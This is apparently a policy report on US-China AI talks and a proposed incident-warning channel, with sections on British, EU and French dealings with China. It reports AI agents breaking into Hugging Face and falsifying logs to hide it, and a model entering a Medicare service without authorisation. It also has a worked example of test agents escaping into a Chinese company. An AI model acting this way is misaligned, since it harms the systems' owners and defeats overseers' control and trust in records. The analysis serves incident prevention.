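Under this arrangement, the Treasury secretary and He Lifeng can probably reach their presidents quickly if either thinks an AI problem is urgent. Asia Society describes the Treasury as close to Trump. He is a vice premier and a member of the Politburo, and is far more senior than the foreign ministry department head who led the Chinese team in Geneva.

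It also gives the officials a reason to keep meeting. The Geneva dialogue had only one round. By September 2026 the trade teams had held eight rounds of consultations, and they had tariff cuts worth $30 billion in each direction to carry out. Officials can discuss AI at the same meetings, although the Chinese accounts of the September talks and the November call suggest that they may spend little time on it.

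**The talks may include few people who understand the technology.** Asia Society warns that the Treasury has not traditionally been important in AI policy and that Bessent's small staff will struggle to coordinate all the agencies that want to take part. It adds that neither government has closed the gap between expertise and authority that weakened the Geneva talks.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's testing centre knows the most about evaluating advanced models but cannot stop a company from releasing one. The National Security Agency has far more influence and wants a major role, but it is an awkward participant in early talks with China because it is an intelligence service. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top secret setting since April 2024 to see whether the models could help someone build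 a nuclear or radiological weapon. The White House cyber office also tried to take the lead, and Trump has since replaced its director.

A June 2026 executive order began to connect these bodies. It directs security agencies to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and encourages developers to give the government access up to 30 days before release. Because participation is voluntary, Bessent can tell the Chinese how the United States tests a model but cannot promise that an American company will submit one.

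He Lifeng's authority also has gaps. He oversees finance, domestic commerce and trade talks with the United States, and has allies in the planning agency. Another vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, is responsible for industry, and a third, Ding Xuexiang, for science and technology. The internet regulator answers to a Party commission that includes Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff. The military reports through a separate chain. Asia Society concludes that the commerce and foreign ministries can negotiate but cannot make the military, security and industrial authorities comply.

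Asia Society expects it to take one or two years to build something better, probably with technical experts working under political supervision. It suggests watching whether Beijing adds Zeng Yi, the head of Beijing-AISI, to its team. It also thinks nuclear and biological misuse may be easier to start with than hacking, because Washington accuses China of cyberattacks on American infrastructure. Bessent's list begins with rogue agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, so he may have chosen the harder subject because it is more urgent.

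Despite the shortage of experts, a duty officer with a telephone number can pass on a warning. But officials who want to compare safety tests, or judge whether a warning is credible, need people who have tested such models themselves.

**Either government could use AI cooperation to win trade concessions.** MacCarthy and Schonander advise keeping export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the AI talks. That will be difficult when the same two officials handle both the AI talks and the trade complaints. A Chinese negotiator who wants relief from chip restrictions could delay work on the incident channel, and an American negotiator could offer technical cooperation in return for purchases of American farm goods.

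Even a sincere request about safety could look like bargaining. According to Asia Society, Chinese researchers argue that they cannot properly assess a model without access to it, and officials in Washington may take that argument as pressure to hand over American technology.

So far, trade disputes have not stopped the dialogue. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Xi still asked for closer coordination on AI risks. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since Xi was hosting the summit and wanted to preserve his relationship with Trump. A long trade dispute with no summit ahead would be a harder test of the dialogue.

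### How far each government is committed

Trump's statements about AI rules have varied with the audience. At the September meeting where he accepted the incident channel, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had some bad elements and "we have to watch it". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented this as a contrast between the two presidents. The day after addressing the APEC leaders, Trump announced joint guardrails with Xi at a press conference where he also said, "Whoever wins SI wins."

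Trump's position is consistent. He rejects rules made by international bodies but will accept an arrangement between the United States and China, which he considers the only serious competitors, as long as it doesn't slow the United States. Such an arrangement could include warnings and perhaps shared testing methods, but it is unlikely to limit what American companies may build.

Chinese statements have changed less. In May the foreign ministry offered to work with Washington on AI development and governance. In September China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Xi asked for human control of AI in both Washington and Shenzhen. But these statements are general, which makes them easier to keep consistent. Neither Xi nor the ministry said in them what a Chinese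 developer would have to do to keep a model under control, or what China would do if a developer failed.

Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university, told Global Times that the United States seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. Bessent, who leads the American side of the dialogue, expressed a similar view in the interview about the military understanding, when he called the lead of American laboratories the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. He treats keeping China behind as a safety measure, which Beijing is unlikely ever to accept.

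## How would a US–China channel for AI incidents work?

The US and Chinese governments would use the channel, which Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026, to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Neither government has said publicly what counts as serious, who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning. The hardest part may be getting China to respond, because Chinese leaders have often refused American calls in a crisis.

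On 20 September, American officials proposed a mechanism for reporting AI incidents that affect national security, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). They excluded chip export controls from the proposal, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The texts that both governments published later that week mention only "incidents", so the agreed wording does not include the national security threshold.

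Bessent has since described a direct line for either government to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that the alert threshold, staffing and follow-up were still unstated. Bessent planned to discuss the line with He Lifeng in Shenzhen that week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). His remarks on 20 November, reported in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, added nothing about how the line would operate.

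### What counts as an incident?

Analysts have suggested different thresholds for using the channel. Paul Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

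In July 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, published provisional recommendations for a channel. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* (Elmgren and Koh, 2026) defines an incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, is compromised or misused, or behaves unexpectedly, and endangers life or property seriously enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less reliable.

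The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's test but might fail the other two, because the agents mainly harmed one company's computer systems. A low threshold would alert officials to such cases early, but officials who receive a warning every week may stop treating warnings as urgent. With a high threshold, they might not use the line until the damage is serious. Gomez and Machado add in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that definitions should cover patterns of incidents. Five small intrusions by the same model could matter more than one large one, but the IAPS definition would not cover them.

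Open-weight models cause a further difficulty. If criminals in a third country used a downloaded Chinese model to attack American hospitals, Beijing might not know about it, and might not accept that the incident involved one of "its" models.

### Who notices, and who decides to send a warning?

The first people to notice an incident will usually work for the developer or the victim. Triolo said both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and would then have to agree when to tell each other. Zeng Yi's study for the World Internet Conference found that few countries have reliable arrangements of this kind. Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting is underdeveloped in both the United States and China, but think it would be riskier to wait for it to mature.

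Even a company that wants to report an incident may find out about it late. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the agents at Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, the records engineers rely on to reconstruct what happened.

After a company reports an incident, an official has to decide whether to tell a rival government. A warning could reveal what an unreleased model can do, which defences it defeated and how little control its developer had. It might also expose the company to lawsuits or sanctions. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how well the two sides protect such information.

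It is also unclear which official would decide, since both governments divide responsibility for AI among many agencies. Xiao (2026) points out in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that much of the expertise also lies outside government, in companies and universities.

Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American end with help from the Commerce Department's testing centre. The State Department already runs the American end of a nuclear risk reduction centre, with a diplomat as director and a senior military officer as deputy. For an AI version, the deputy could come from the testing centre. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, or the Cyberspace Administration could lead, which would connect the channel more directly to technical experts. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts because political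 disputes tend to disrupt military contacts first.

Warnings would be slow if each one needed clearance from several agencies, so the governments could agree in advance on a few cases in which a duty officer may send a message without it. But the most dangerous incidents would need to go to the two countries' leaders. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that both leaders should hear quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems.

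### What would the message contain?

Under the July proposal, officials would send only technical facts about an incident. They would not use the line to assign blame, exchange intelligence or argue about AI governance. Elmgren and Koh suggest basing a standard form on existing work, such as the OECD's reporting framework for AI incidents.

OpenAI's public account of the Australian case shows what a first message might include. The company said one model had entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, and said it had no evidence of access to individual patients' records. A foreign government would want to know when the incident happened, what the system was doing, how far it got and whether it took anything.

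Some warnings sent through the channel will be wrong. War on the Rocks describes a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in spring 2026, during American operations against Iran. An official who passed on such a report in good faith would make a crisis worse.

A government could also lie, describing its own spying as an accident involving a runaway agent, or send an alert to find out how much the other side had noticed. Similar distrust undermined the 2015 cyber agreement, in which Washington and Beijing promised not to steal commercial secrets "with the intent" of helping their companies. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, points out in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that neither trusted the other to judge intent, and he thinks the agreement's failure is a warning for AI talks. A message that lists times and network addresses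 is harder to abuse than a general assurance, because the recipient can compare it with its own logs.

### Would anyone answer?

The United States and China have had a telephone link between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. In 2016 they added a hotline on cybercrime. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) reviews how such contacts worked in practice.

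| Crisis | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1999: NATO bombs the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Jiang Zemin refuses President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001: American and Chinese military aircraft collide | China's foreign ministry takes 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2016: a Chinese vessel seizes an American underwater drone | The crew acknowledges American radio messages, then ignores them |
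| Autumn 2020: Beijing fears an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley reassures his Chinese counterpart over the defence link |
| 2022: Nancy Pelosi visits Taiwan | The US defence secretary and Milley cannot reach their counterparts |
| February 2023: the United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | China's defence minister refuses a call over the defence link |

Chinese leaders had several reasons for not answering. They tend to think hotlines encourage American forces to operate near China by making it safer to do so. Chinese strategists also write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage. Officials below the top wait until the leadership has agreed on a response, which can take days, and a junior officer who spoke to the Americans without permission could be accused of being under foreign influence.

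The 2020 call is the most encouraging precedent. Beijing thought an attack might be close and wanted reassurance, whereas in the balloon case the American government was demanding answers. If this pattern holds, Chinese officials would be more likely to reply when American AI agents had broken into Chinese systems than when Chinese agents had broken into American ones. But the 2020 call succeeded partly because the Pentagon had learned through unofficial dialogues what Beijing feared.

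The American and Soviet governments made better use of their crisis lines. They set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 1987 they agreed to create nuclear risk reduction centres, which also began covering cyber crises in 2013. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn President Putin about election interference.

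During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both had reason to fear a surprise attack, and their forces were roughly equal. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that China, as the weaker military power, cannot risk being as open. China is closer to the United States in AI than in military power, which may help, but a country that is slightly behind still has reasons for secrecy.

The design of the line could help too. The defence link is a poor model because officials must request a call 48 hours in advance, according to Elmgren and Koh. Christian Ruhl, who made an early case for an AI hotline in Lawfare in 2024, recommends text instead of voice for crisis lines. The first US–Soviet hotline used telegraph machines to give leaders time to read and think. On a text line, a Chinese duty officer could also tell the Americans that their message had arrived without giving a formal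 reply or committing China to anything. More simply, Xiao suggests that each relevant agency name an emergency contact and that the two governments build something more formal later.

### What happens after the first message?

The recipient could simply file the warning, or it could ask technical questions, help contain the incident or join a later review. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes *incident reporting* from *incident response*, the work of containing harm, in its slides for a US government workshop, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Elmgren and Koh use this distinction in their three-tier plan for the channel.

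Xiao writes that the people who contained the OpenAI agent at Hugging Face used an open-source model developed by China's Z.ai. They didn't need an official channel because they could use the model without asking Beijing. But responders to a future incident might need information that only a Chinese company has.

The July proposal would keep the channel voluntary, with no enforceable duties. This makes it easier to accept, but a government could ignore every message without breaking a promise. Elmgren and Koh also worry that China might demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. They think the best protection is for both sides to feel equally at risk, and they see some signs of this, such as China's 2025 national emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics.

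### A standing dialogue, and the maritime precedent

In September 2026 IAPS proposed something larger. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, want regular meetings at which officials would do four things:

- agree on definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents
- share information about incidents and domestic rules
- set up procedures for notifying each other
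- consult after an incident and review what happened.

A coordinating group would supervise specialist subgroups that include technical officials and people from industry. The July paper proposed a civilian channel. The September proposal adds military subgroups and would adapt existing defence channels to handle physical incidents involving military AI, such as a collision involving an autonomous vessel. This would cover more of the danger, but part of the work would then depend on defence contacts, which Beijing has suspended most often.

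Godek and Elmgren's model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which US and Chinese officers meet to discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. They conclude from this and similar arrangements that talks can last if they are regular and narrow and benefit both sides.

The agreement's record supports them only partly. China suspended the talks in 2022 over American contacts with Taiwan, according to the South China Morning Post. The working group did not meet between December 2021 and April 2024 (Clark, in *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*), so it was not operating when the balloon crossed the United States.

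Since then the talks have been fairly resilient. Officers met in Shanghai in April 2025, during a trade war, and in Hawaii that November. In Shanghai, the Americans objected to unsafe Chinese manoeuvres and the Chinese to American reconnaissance near their coast, according to AP's *US and Chinese military officials hold talks on maritime security*. At the latest meeting, in Honolulu in May 2026, officers also reviewed how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, The Standard's *Chinese US militaries hold candid talks on air and maritime safety* reports.

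The maritime meetings are good evidence that the two governments can keep reviewing incidents after the fact and can restart talks after a break. They are poor evidence that the governments would talk during an emergency, since they aren't meant for that. AI incidents are also harder to review, because a government may have to ask a private company what its AI agents did, whereas a navy knows where its ships are and can give them orders.

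Some Chinese experts want something similar. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging incident reports and setting up crisis communication. But she insists on reciprocity and says China would not accept a framework defined by the United States alone, AI Safety in China reports. Washington could meet that condition by drafting the definitions with Chinese officials from the start.

### A worked example

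In July 2026, a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Suppose an American company is running a similar test and its agents break into a Chinese cloud company. The timings are invented, except for the 48 hours' notice for the defence link. The right-hand column assumes that American law requires the developer to report the incident and that China has a duty officer staffing the line.

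| Hour | Without a channel | With a channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agents leave the test and enter the Chinese company's servers. Neither government knows. | The same |
| 4 | The Chinese company sees an intrusion from American addresses and tells the authorities. | The same |
| 8 | The developer discovers the escape, stops the agents and calls its lawyers. | The developer stops the agents and reports to the designated US office. |
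| 10 | Chinese officials suspect an American state attack and prepare a response. | The US office sends the start time, the addresses involved and the time the agents stopped. |
| 11 | American officials hear about the incident and look for someone to call. | The Chinese duty officer confirms receipt. Engineers compare the addresses with their logs. |
| 24 | The US embassy says it was an accident. Beijing cannot check this. | The logs match and the intrusion has stopped. Chinese leaders still have to choose a response, but they have evidence of an accident. |
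| 59 | A call over the defence link becomes possible, if the Americans asked for one at hour 11. | Engineers on both sides look for stolen passwords and remaining access. |

The channel makes no difference for the first eight hours. It helps between hours 10 and 59, when Chinese leaders would otherwise have to decide with little information. If the developer took two weeks to discover the escape, or never told the government, the channel wouldn't help at all. The message isn't conclusive evidence of an accident, since a spy agency could send the same one. But the agency would have to give up its access to the servers and identify the addresses it had used, so lying would require a fairly large sacrifice.

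If the roles were reversed and AI agents from a Chinese developer broke into an American bank, the Chinese duty officer would have to admit a Chinese failure to Washington, probably before the leadership had agreed on what to say. Judging by past crises, this message would take longer to arrive.

Some incidents would move too fast for either version, and a message at hour 10 would come too late. American and Chinese security experts warned in September that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other country had attacked (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026)). The experts propose a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI and limits set in advance, including human control over major cyberattacks (The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China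 minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*).

### Does the line need agreed terms first?

Some doubt that a hotline can work before the two governments agree on its purpose. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, calls an AI hotline a step in the right direction. But he argues that without shared criteria for sending a warning and a common understanding of how to respond, either side could still mistake a technical accident for an attack. Kimmel adds that an agreement means little if the parties define its terms differently, which is a risk with a word like *anquan*. Another danger, raised in *War on the Rocks*, is that negotiating such measures becomes an end in itself.

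Supporters reply that the two governments can work out the terms while they use the line. Godek and Elmgren make definitions the first task of their dialogue, and Elmgren and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges so that staff already know the procedure when something goes wrong. Kimmel shares some of the sceptics' doubts but still recommends that the governments talk directly about the incidents each has seen and what it learned from them. Washington could begin with the Hugging Face incident, since much of it is already public.

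The supporters have the better argument about definitions. In the worked example, Chinese engineers could check the addresses without agreeing on the meaning of "incident", and duty officers would need only a short list of examples to know when to write. The supporters' answer to the record of unanswered calls is weaker. China's defence minister refused the American call in 2023 because, his ministry said, Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue. Better definitions would not have changed his mind, and they wouldn't protect the AI channel in the next dispute over Taiwan.

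## How have Britain, the EU and other Western governments dealt with China on AI risk?

Britain and the EU have both held official talks with China that covered AI, but these have mostly produced promises to keep talking and support for UN texts. Neither has an agreement with Beijing as specific as the American ones on nuclear decisions and incident warnings. France obtained a very general joint declaration on AI from Xi in 2024. Britain now wants a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the G20 summit it will host in November 2027, and this would need both American and Chinese support.

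### Britain's AI talks with China

*How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) urged Foreign Secretary David Lammy to raise AI safety on his October 2024 visit to Beijing, as one of the few subjects on which British and Chinese interests matched. Both countries had reason to fear misuse of AI by terrorists and models that deceive their developers. Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had both called for measures against loss of control over AI. Singer thought Britain could act as a bridge between the United States and China because it had brought their officials together at Bletchley.

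He suggested starting with the proposals in the scientists' Venice statement. He wanted Britain to keep away from China's rules on political content, and to check that technical exchanges did not help Chinese developers build stronger models. The argument about common interests has held up well. The idea of a bridge depended on Washington wanting one, but three months later Trump took office and let the American talks lapse.

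Britain agreed its own channel on AI with China in January 2025, when Rachel Reeves, the finance minister, met Vice Premier He Lifeng in Beijing. The outcomes document, the UK government's *2025 UK-China Economic and Financial Dialogue* (2025), has 69 paragraphs on subjects including bond markets and pet food. One commits both governments to "holding a channel of communication on AI" and welcomes the contributions of the AI safety summits and WAIC. The document is not legally binding. Britain secured He's agreement to a channel on AI 20 months before he discussed one with Bessent, although the British text does not mention emergencies.

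China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, visited London in February 2025, two days after the Paris AI summit, where China had signed the final statement and Britain had not. He and the British foreign secretary, David Lammy, agreed to do more together on AI, according to CGTN's *China, UK strengthen ties on AI, climate and global issues* (2025). The China-Britain Business Council's *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Visits UK for 10th China-UK Strategic Dialogue* records that the Chinese foreign ministry's list of results put AI next to financial services and clean energy, which suggests a plan for trade more than one for preventing disasters.

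On 20 May 2025 British and Chinese officials met in Beijing for what AI Safety in China describes as the first AI dialogue between the two governments. Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, chaired it with Chris Jones of the British Foreign Office. China's planning agency, its science and industry ministries and the Cyberspace Administration also sent officials. The Americans had met much the same group of agencies in Geneva a year earlier, but the department for North America had led the Chinese team there. The choice of arms control officials this time may mean that Beijing saw the British talks more as a discussion of AI itself than as a way to manage relations with Britain.

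The dialogue produced modest results. *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records an agreement to keep communicating about global AI governance, to carry out the UN's Global Digital Compact and to help developing countries build up their capacity. China regularly asks for all of these at the UN. The account does not mention loss of control, model testing or incidents. But the meeting gave British officials a rare chance to hear from the Chinese agencies responsible, in a year when Washington and Beijing held no official AI talks.

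There may have been a second round, but this is unconfirmed. *China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026), by the regulatory news service MLex, describes a meeting in Beijing on 20 May 2026 with the same chairs and departments. The match is so close that MLex could have put the wrong year on the 2025 statement. However, the article says the officials met on a Wednesday, which fits 2026 but not 2025, and it gives Jones a different job title.

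### Hacking talks and leaders' meetings

British and Chinese security officials have also set up a Cyber Dialogue, after a series of hacking accusations. Bloomberg's *UK and China Set Up Forum on Cyberattacks to Lower Tensions* (2026) reported on 20 January that it should help them communicate better, discuss deterrence in private and prevent disputes from escalating. Neither government has published the agreement, so it is unclear whether the dialogue covers attacks by runaway AI agents. If it does, Britain already has a forum with China for the kind of incident that Washington and Beijing want to warn each other about.

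Outside experts had met on a similar subject the week before. Peking University's *UK–China Think Tank Dialogue on Cybersecurity 2026 Was Successfully Held* (2026) describes two days of talks with the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, about ransomware and cross-border cybercrime. Companies and university researchers took part.

Prime Minister Keir Starmer visited Beijing at the end of that month. AI does not appear in the UK government's readouts of his two main meetings, *PM meeting with President Xi Jinping of China* (2026) and *PM meeting with Chinese Premier Li Qiang* (2026). The first refers only to "areas of mutual interest", while the second lists trade, a services partnership, national security and climate change. Both texts are short, so Starmer may still have raised AI, but his office didn't consider it worth announcing.

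AI returned to the agenda in June, when Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper went to China. The British summary, *Foreign Secretary completes landmark trip to China and India* (2026), lists AI as a focus of her trip, along with the Strait of Hormuz and Ukraine. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, *The 11th China-UK Strategic Dialogue Held in Beijing* (2026), records Cooper offering deeper cooperation on AI but includes no remarks from her about its risks. *Businesses welcome UK foreign secretary's south China visit* (Birbeck, 2026) reports that she told business leaders in Shenzhen that the two countries had been discussing AI's potential.

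Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and spoke to Xi by telephone in early September. *Xi and Burnham* (2026), an agency summary of the call, mentions technology and finance as shared interests and says Burnham raised Ukraine, Hong Kong and human rights, among other subjects. It does not mention AI, although within three weeks Burnham was offering to help broker a global AI agreement.

### Has the AI Security Institute worked with Chinese bodies?

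Britain's AI Security Institute has no publicly known joint tests or agreements with Chinese organisations. The Chinese account of the 2025 dialogue does not name the institute, though its parent department sent officials. The contact on record is indirect. Staff from the institute, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory contributed to the same research agenda in Singapore, and the Shanghai laboratory uses the institute's testing software, which anyone can download.

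The AI Security Institute does study Chinese models whose weights are public. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. British officials therefore know a fair amount about what Chinese models can do, but much less about how Chinese developers test their models or what they leave unreleased.

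The institute's agreements with friendly countries show what closer contact would involve. Under the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the British and Canadian institutes will exchange information on frontier risks and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The text printed in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* adds that sensitive reports may go through the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). China is unlikely to be offered that channel.

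### The Manchester Compact

Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency and seek a single set of global principles and standards, as Kauno diena's *Andy Burnhamas* reported. On 30 November he gave a committee of MPs the outline. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* sets out four principles:

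- People keep control of AI systems and are able to notice problems and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts assess how well companies manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public, for example through science and medicine.

China could accept the first and last of these fairly easily. Xi already says that AI must remain under human control, and Chinese diplomats often talk about sharing the benefits. The middle two are harder because Beijing would have to let independent experts judge Chinese companies, and Washington would have to support duties for American developers that it has so far kept voluntary. A G20 text with little on reporting and independent checks would be much easier to agree on, but would add little to the Bletchley Declaration.

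Burnham wants leaders to approve the compact in Manchester on 27–28 November 2027. He told MPs the world could not wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

Britain has few AI rules of its own to show other countries. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham's government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. A Chinese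 negotiator could reasonably ask why China should open its developers to independent assessment when Britain does not require this of anyone.

*Politico* has reported further doubts, which the Greek site enikos.gr summarised on 4 December. Burnham and his team worked on the four principles over the weekend before he presented them. Tim Clement-Jones, who chairs a parliamentary group on AI, said the principles needed much more work. An unnamed MP from Burnham's party called the approach chaotic and claimed that neither Beijing nor Washington knew what Britain wanted from the G20. British officials do not expect a separate session on AI in Miami, and a former British G20 negotiator said detailed talks would begin only in 2027.

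Some people in the British government have a less ambitious plan. They would start with technical standards, many of which already exist in draft, that AI companies could largely police themselves. They would leave a formal agreement on regulation until later because the United States, China or both would probably resist it. This plan is more likely to produce something by next November. It would also let Chinese and American engineers agree on, say, the contents of an incident report while their governments kept arguing about who should make the rules. But letting companies police themselves would not give Burnham the independent checks he asked for.

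### An honest broker?

Burnham told reporters before the UN meeting that Britain's relations with the EU, the United States and China, along with the institute's expertise, could make the country an "honest broker" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). The same week he announced a partnership with the US Department of War on military AI. It aims to deliver "trusted, interoperable capabilities that enhance deterrence", according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. Chinese officials would probably assume that China is one of the countries the partnership is meant to deter.

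In its annual report for 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged it "highly likely" that China would routinely use AI for hacking by 2028. Mao Ning, China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, replied on 4 November that Britain was using hacking allegations as a pretext to hold back Chinese AI. She said this "hurts the UK's credibility" in cooperation on AI governance and called for new rules at the UN, according to Xinhua's *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK* (2026). She spoke before Burnham set out his compact, to which there is no known Chinese response.

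American officials don't seem to have replied to it either, but their treatment of Burnham's earlier plans was discouraging. The Armenian site Mitk reported that in September the White House told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain until American testers had confirmed that the models posed no threat to US systems. At the UN that week, Finland and Norway launched a declaration on human control of frontier AI, which 22 countries supported, but not the United States or Britain. A person familiar with the British government's thinking said it feared that signing formal agreements at this stage would alienate the White House. That fear will make it hard for Britain, as a mediator, to propose a text that China likes if Trump dislikes it.

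The clearest British offer to China came from Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. On 5 December 2026 she told a conference in Doha that the Chinese government "has a valuable voice" on AI. She said the two sides could agree on crisis hotlines, incident reporting, testing and the principle that humans must remain in control, Wickham reported in *UK MI6 chief urges crisis hotlines to address 'unprecedented' AI danger*. It was only her second public appearance as head of the service, according to *UK MI6 spy chief warns of AI peril* (2026), so the government presumably approved of the message.

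Metreweli argued that no country can make the technology safe alone, because "a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere" (Pylas, 2026, *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead*). She did not say which governments a hotline would connect. Chinese officials may also hesitate to accept a foreign spy service's proposal for more openness. But her list is narrower than Burnham's and closer to what Beijing has already agreed with Washington.

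### The EU and France

The EU's main forum for discussing AI with China is the High-level Digital Dialogue. The latest known round, in Beijing on 18 September 2023, was the first in three years and took place during a dispute over Chinese subsidies for electric cars, according to VOA's *China and EU Hold Talks on AI, Cross-Border Data Flow* (2023). European Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová and Chinese Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led the talks. The agenda covered AI, online platforms, industrial data and the safety of products sold online, according to *EU-China* (2023) by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

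Jourová raised extreme risks from AI and wanted China to help design "effective governance at the multilateral level", ANSA (2023) reported. At the same meeting, she asked for a clear commitment to human rights and cited a UN report on the use of AI against people in Xinjiang. Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner for the internal market, stressed that the EU and China had "distinct approaches and systems", according to IAPP (2023). He saw the dialogue as a chance to explain the EU's digital rules. The two sides also agreed to resume a separate dialogue on communications technology. American officials similarly mixed complaint and cooperation in Geneva eight months after the meeting.

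All this happened before Bletchley, and the EU has since gained a more direct way of dealing with Chinese companies. Its AI Office can investigate those that offer general-purpose models in Europe, whether or not the Chinese government wants to talk. The office's staff also contributed to the Singapore agenda alongside Chinese testers. EU and Chinese leaders have been slower to agree, and the only joint statement from their July 2025 summit was about climate change.

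France has gone further than the EU as a whole. Presidents Macron and Xi issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance in Paris in May 2024. In it, China said it intended to take part in the AI summit France was planning and invited France to WAIC in Shanghai. Zhang went to Paris for the summit in February 2025, and Macron's envoy Anne Bouverot spoke at WAIC that July. The declaration probably helped bring about these visits, although China had sent officials to the two earlier summits without one. The declaration has not led to any announced joint testing or exchange of incident reports.

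### Germany, Canada and Australia

Canada, Germany and Australia meet China on AI risk in some of the same multilateral settings as Britain, and all three signed the Bletchley Declaration with China. Their recent agreements on frontier AI are with like-minded governments. Canada renewed its partnership with Britain in October 2026. The AI Security Institute lists a joint statement that Germany and Britain issued in June. The British and Australian institutes agreed in May to track how attackers could use frontier models, according to ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks* (2026).

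In April, Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, spoke of working with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada to help shape a technology dominated by the United States and China, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The middle powers do not always act together. Canada and Australia signed declarations on controlling frontier AI at the UN in September, apparently the same text that Britain avoided. Wendy Hall, the British computer scientist, worries that France, Canada and the EU could push Britain out of a leading role.

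### Fewer leaders' deals, borrowed models

Britain's record with China differs from Washington's in several ways.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Most senior people behind a joint text on AI | The two presidents | A finance minister and a vice premier |
| Official AI talks | Geneva 2024, New York 2026 | Beijing 2025, possibly again in 2026 |
| Warnings about incidents | AI channel agreed in September 2026, details missing | Cyber Dialogue since January 2026, terms unpublished |
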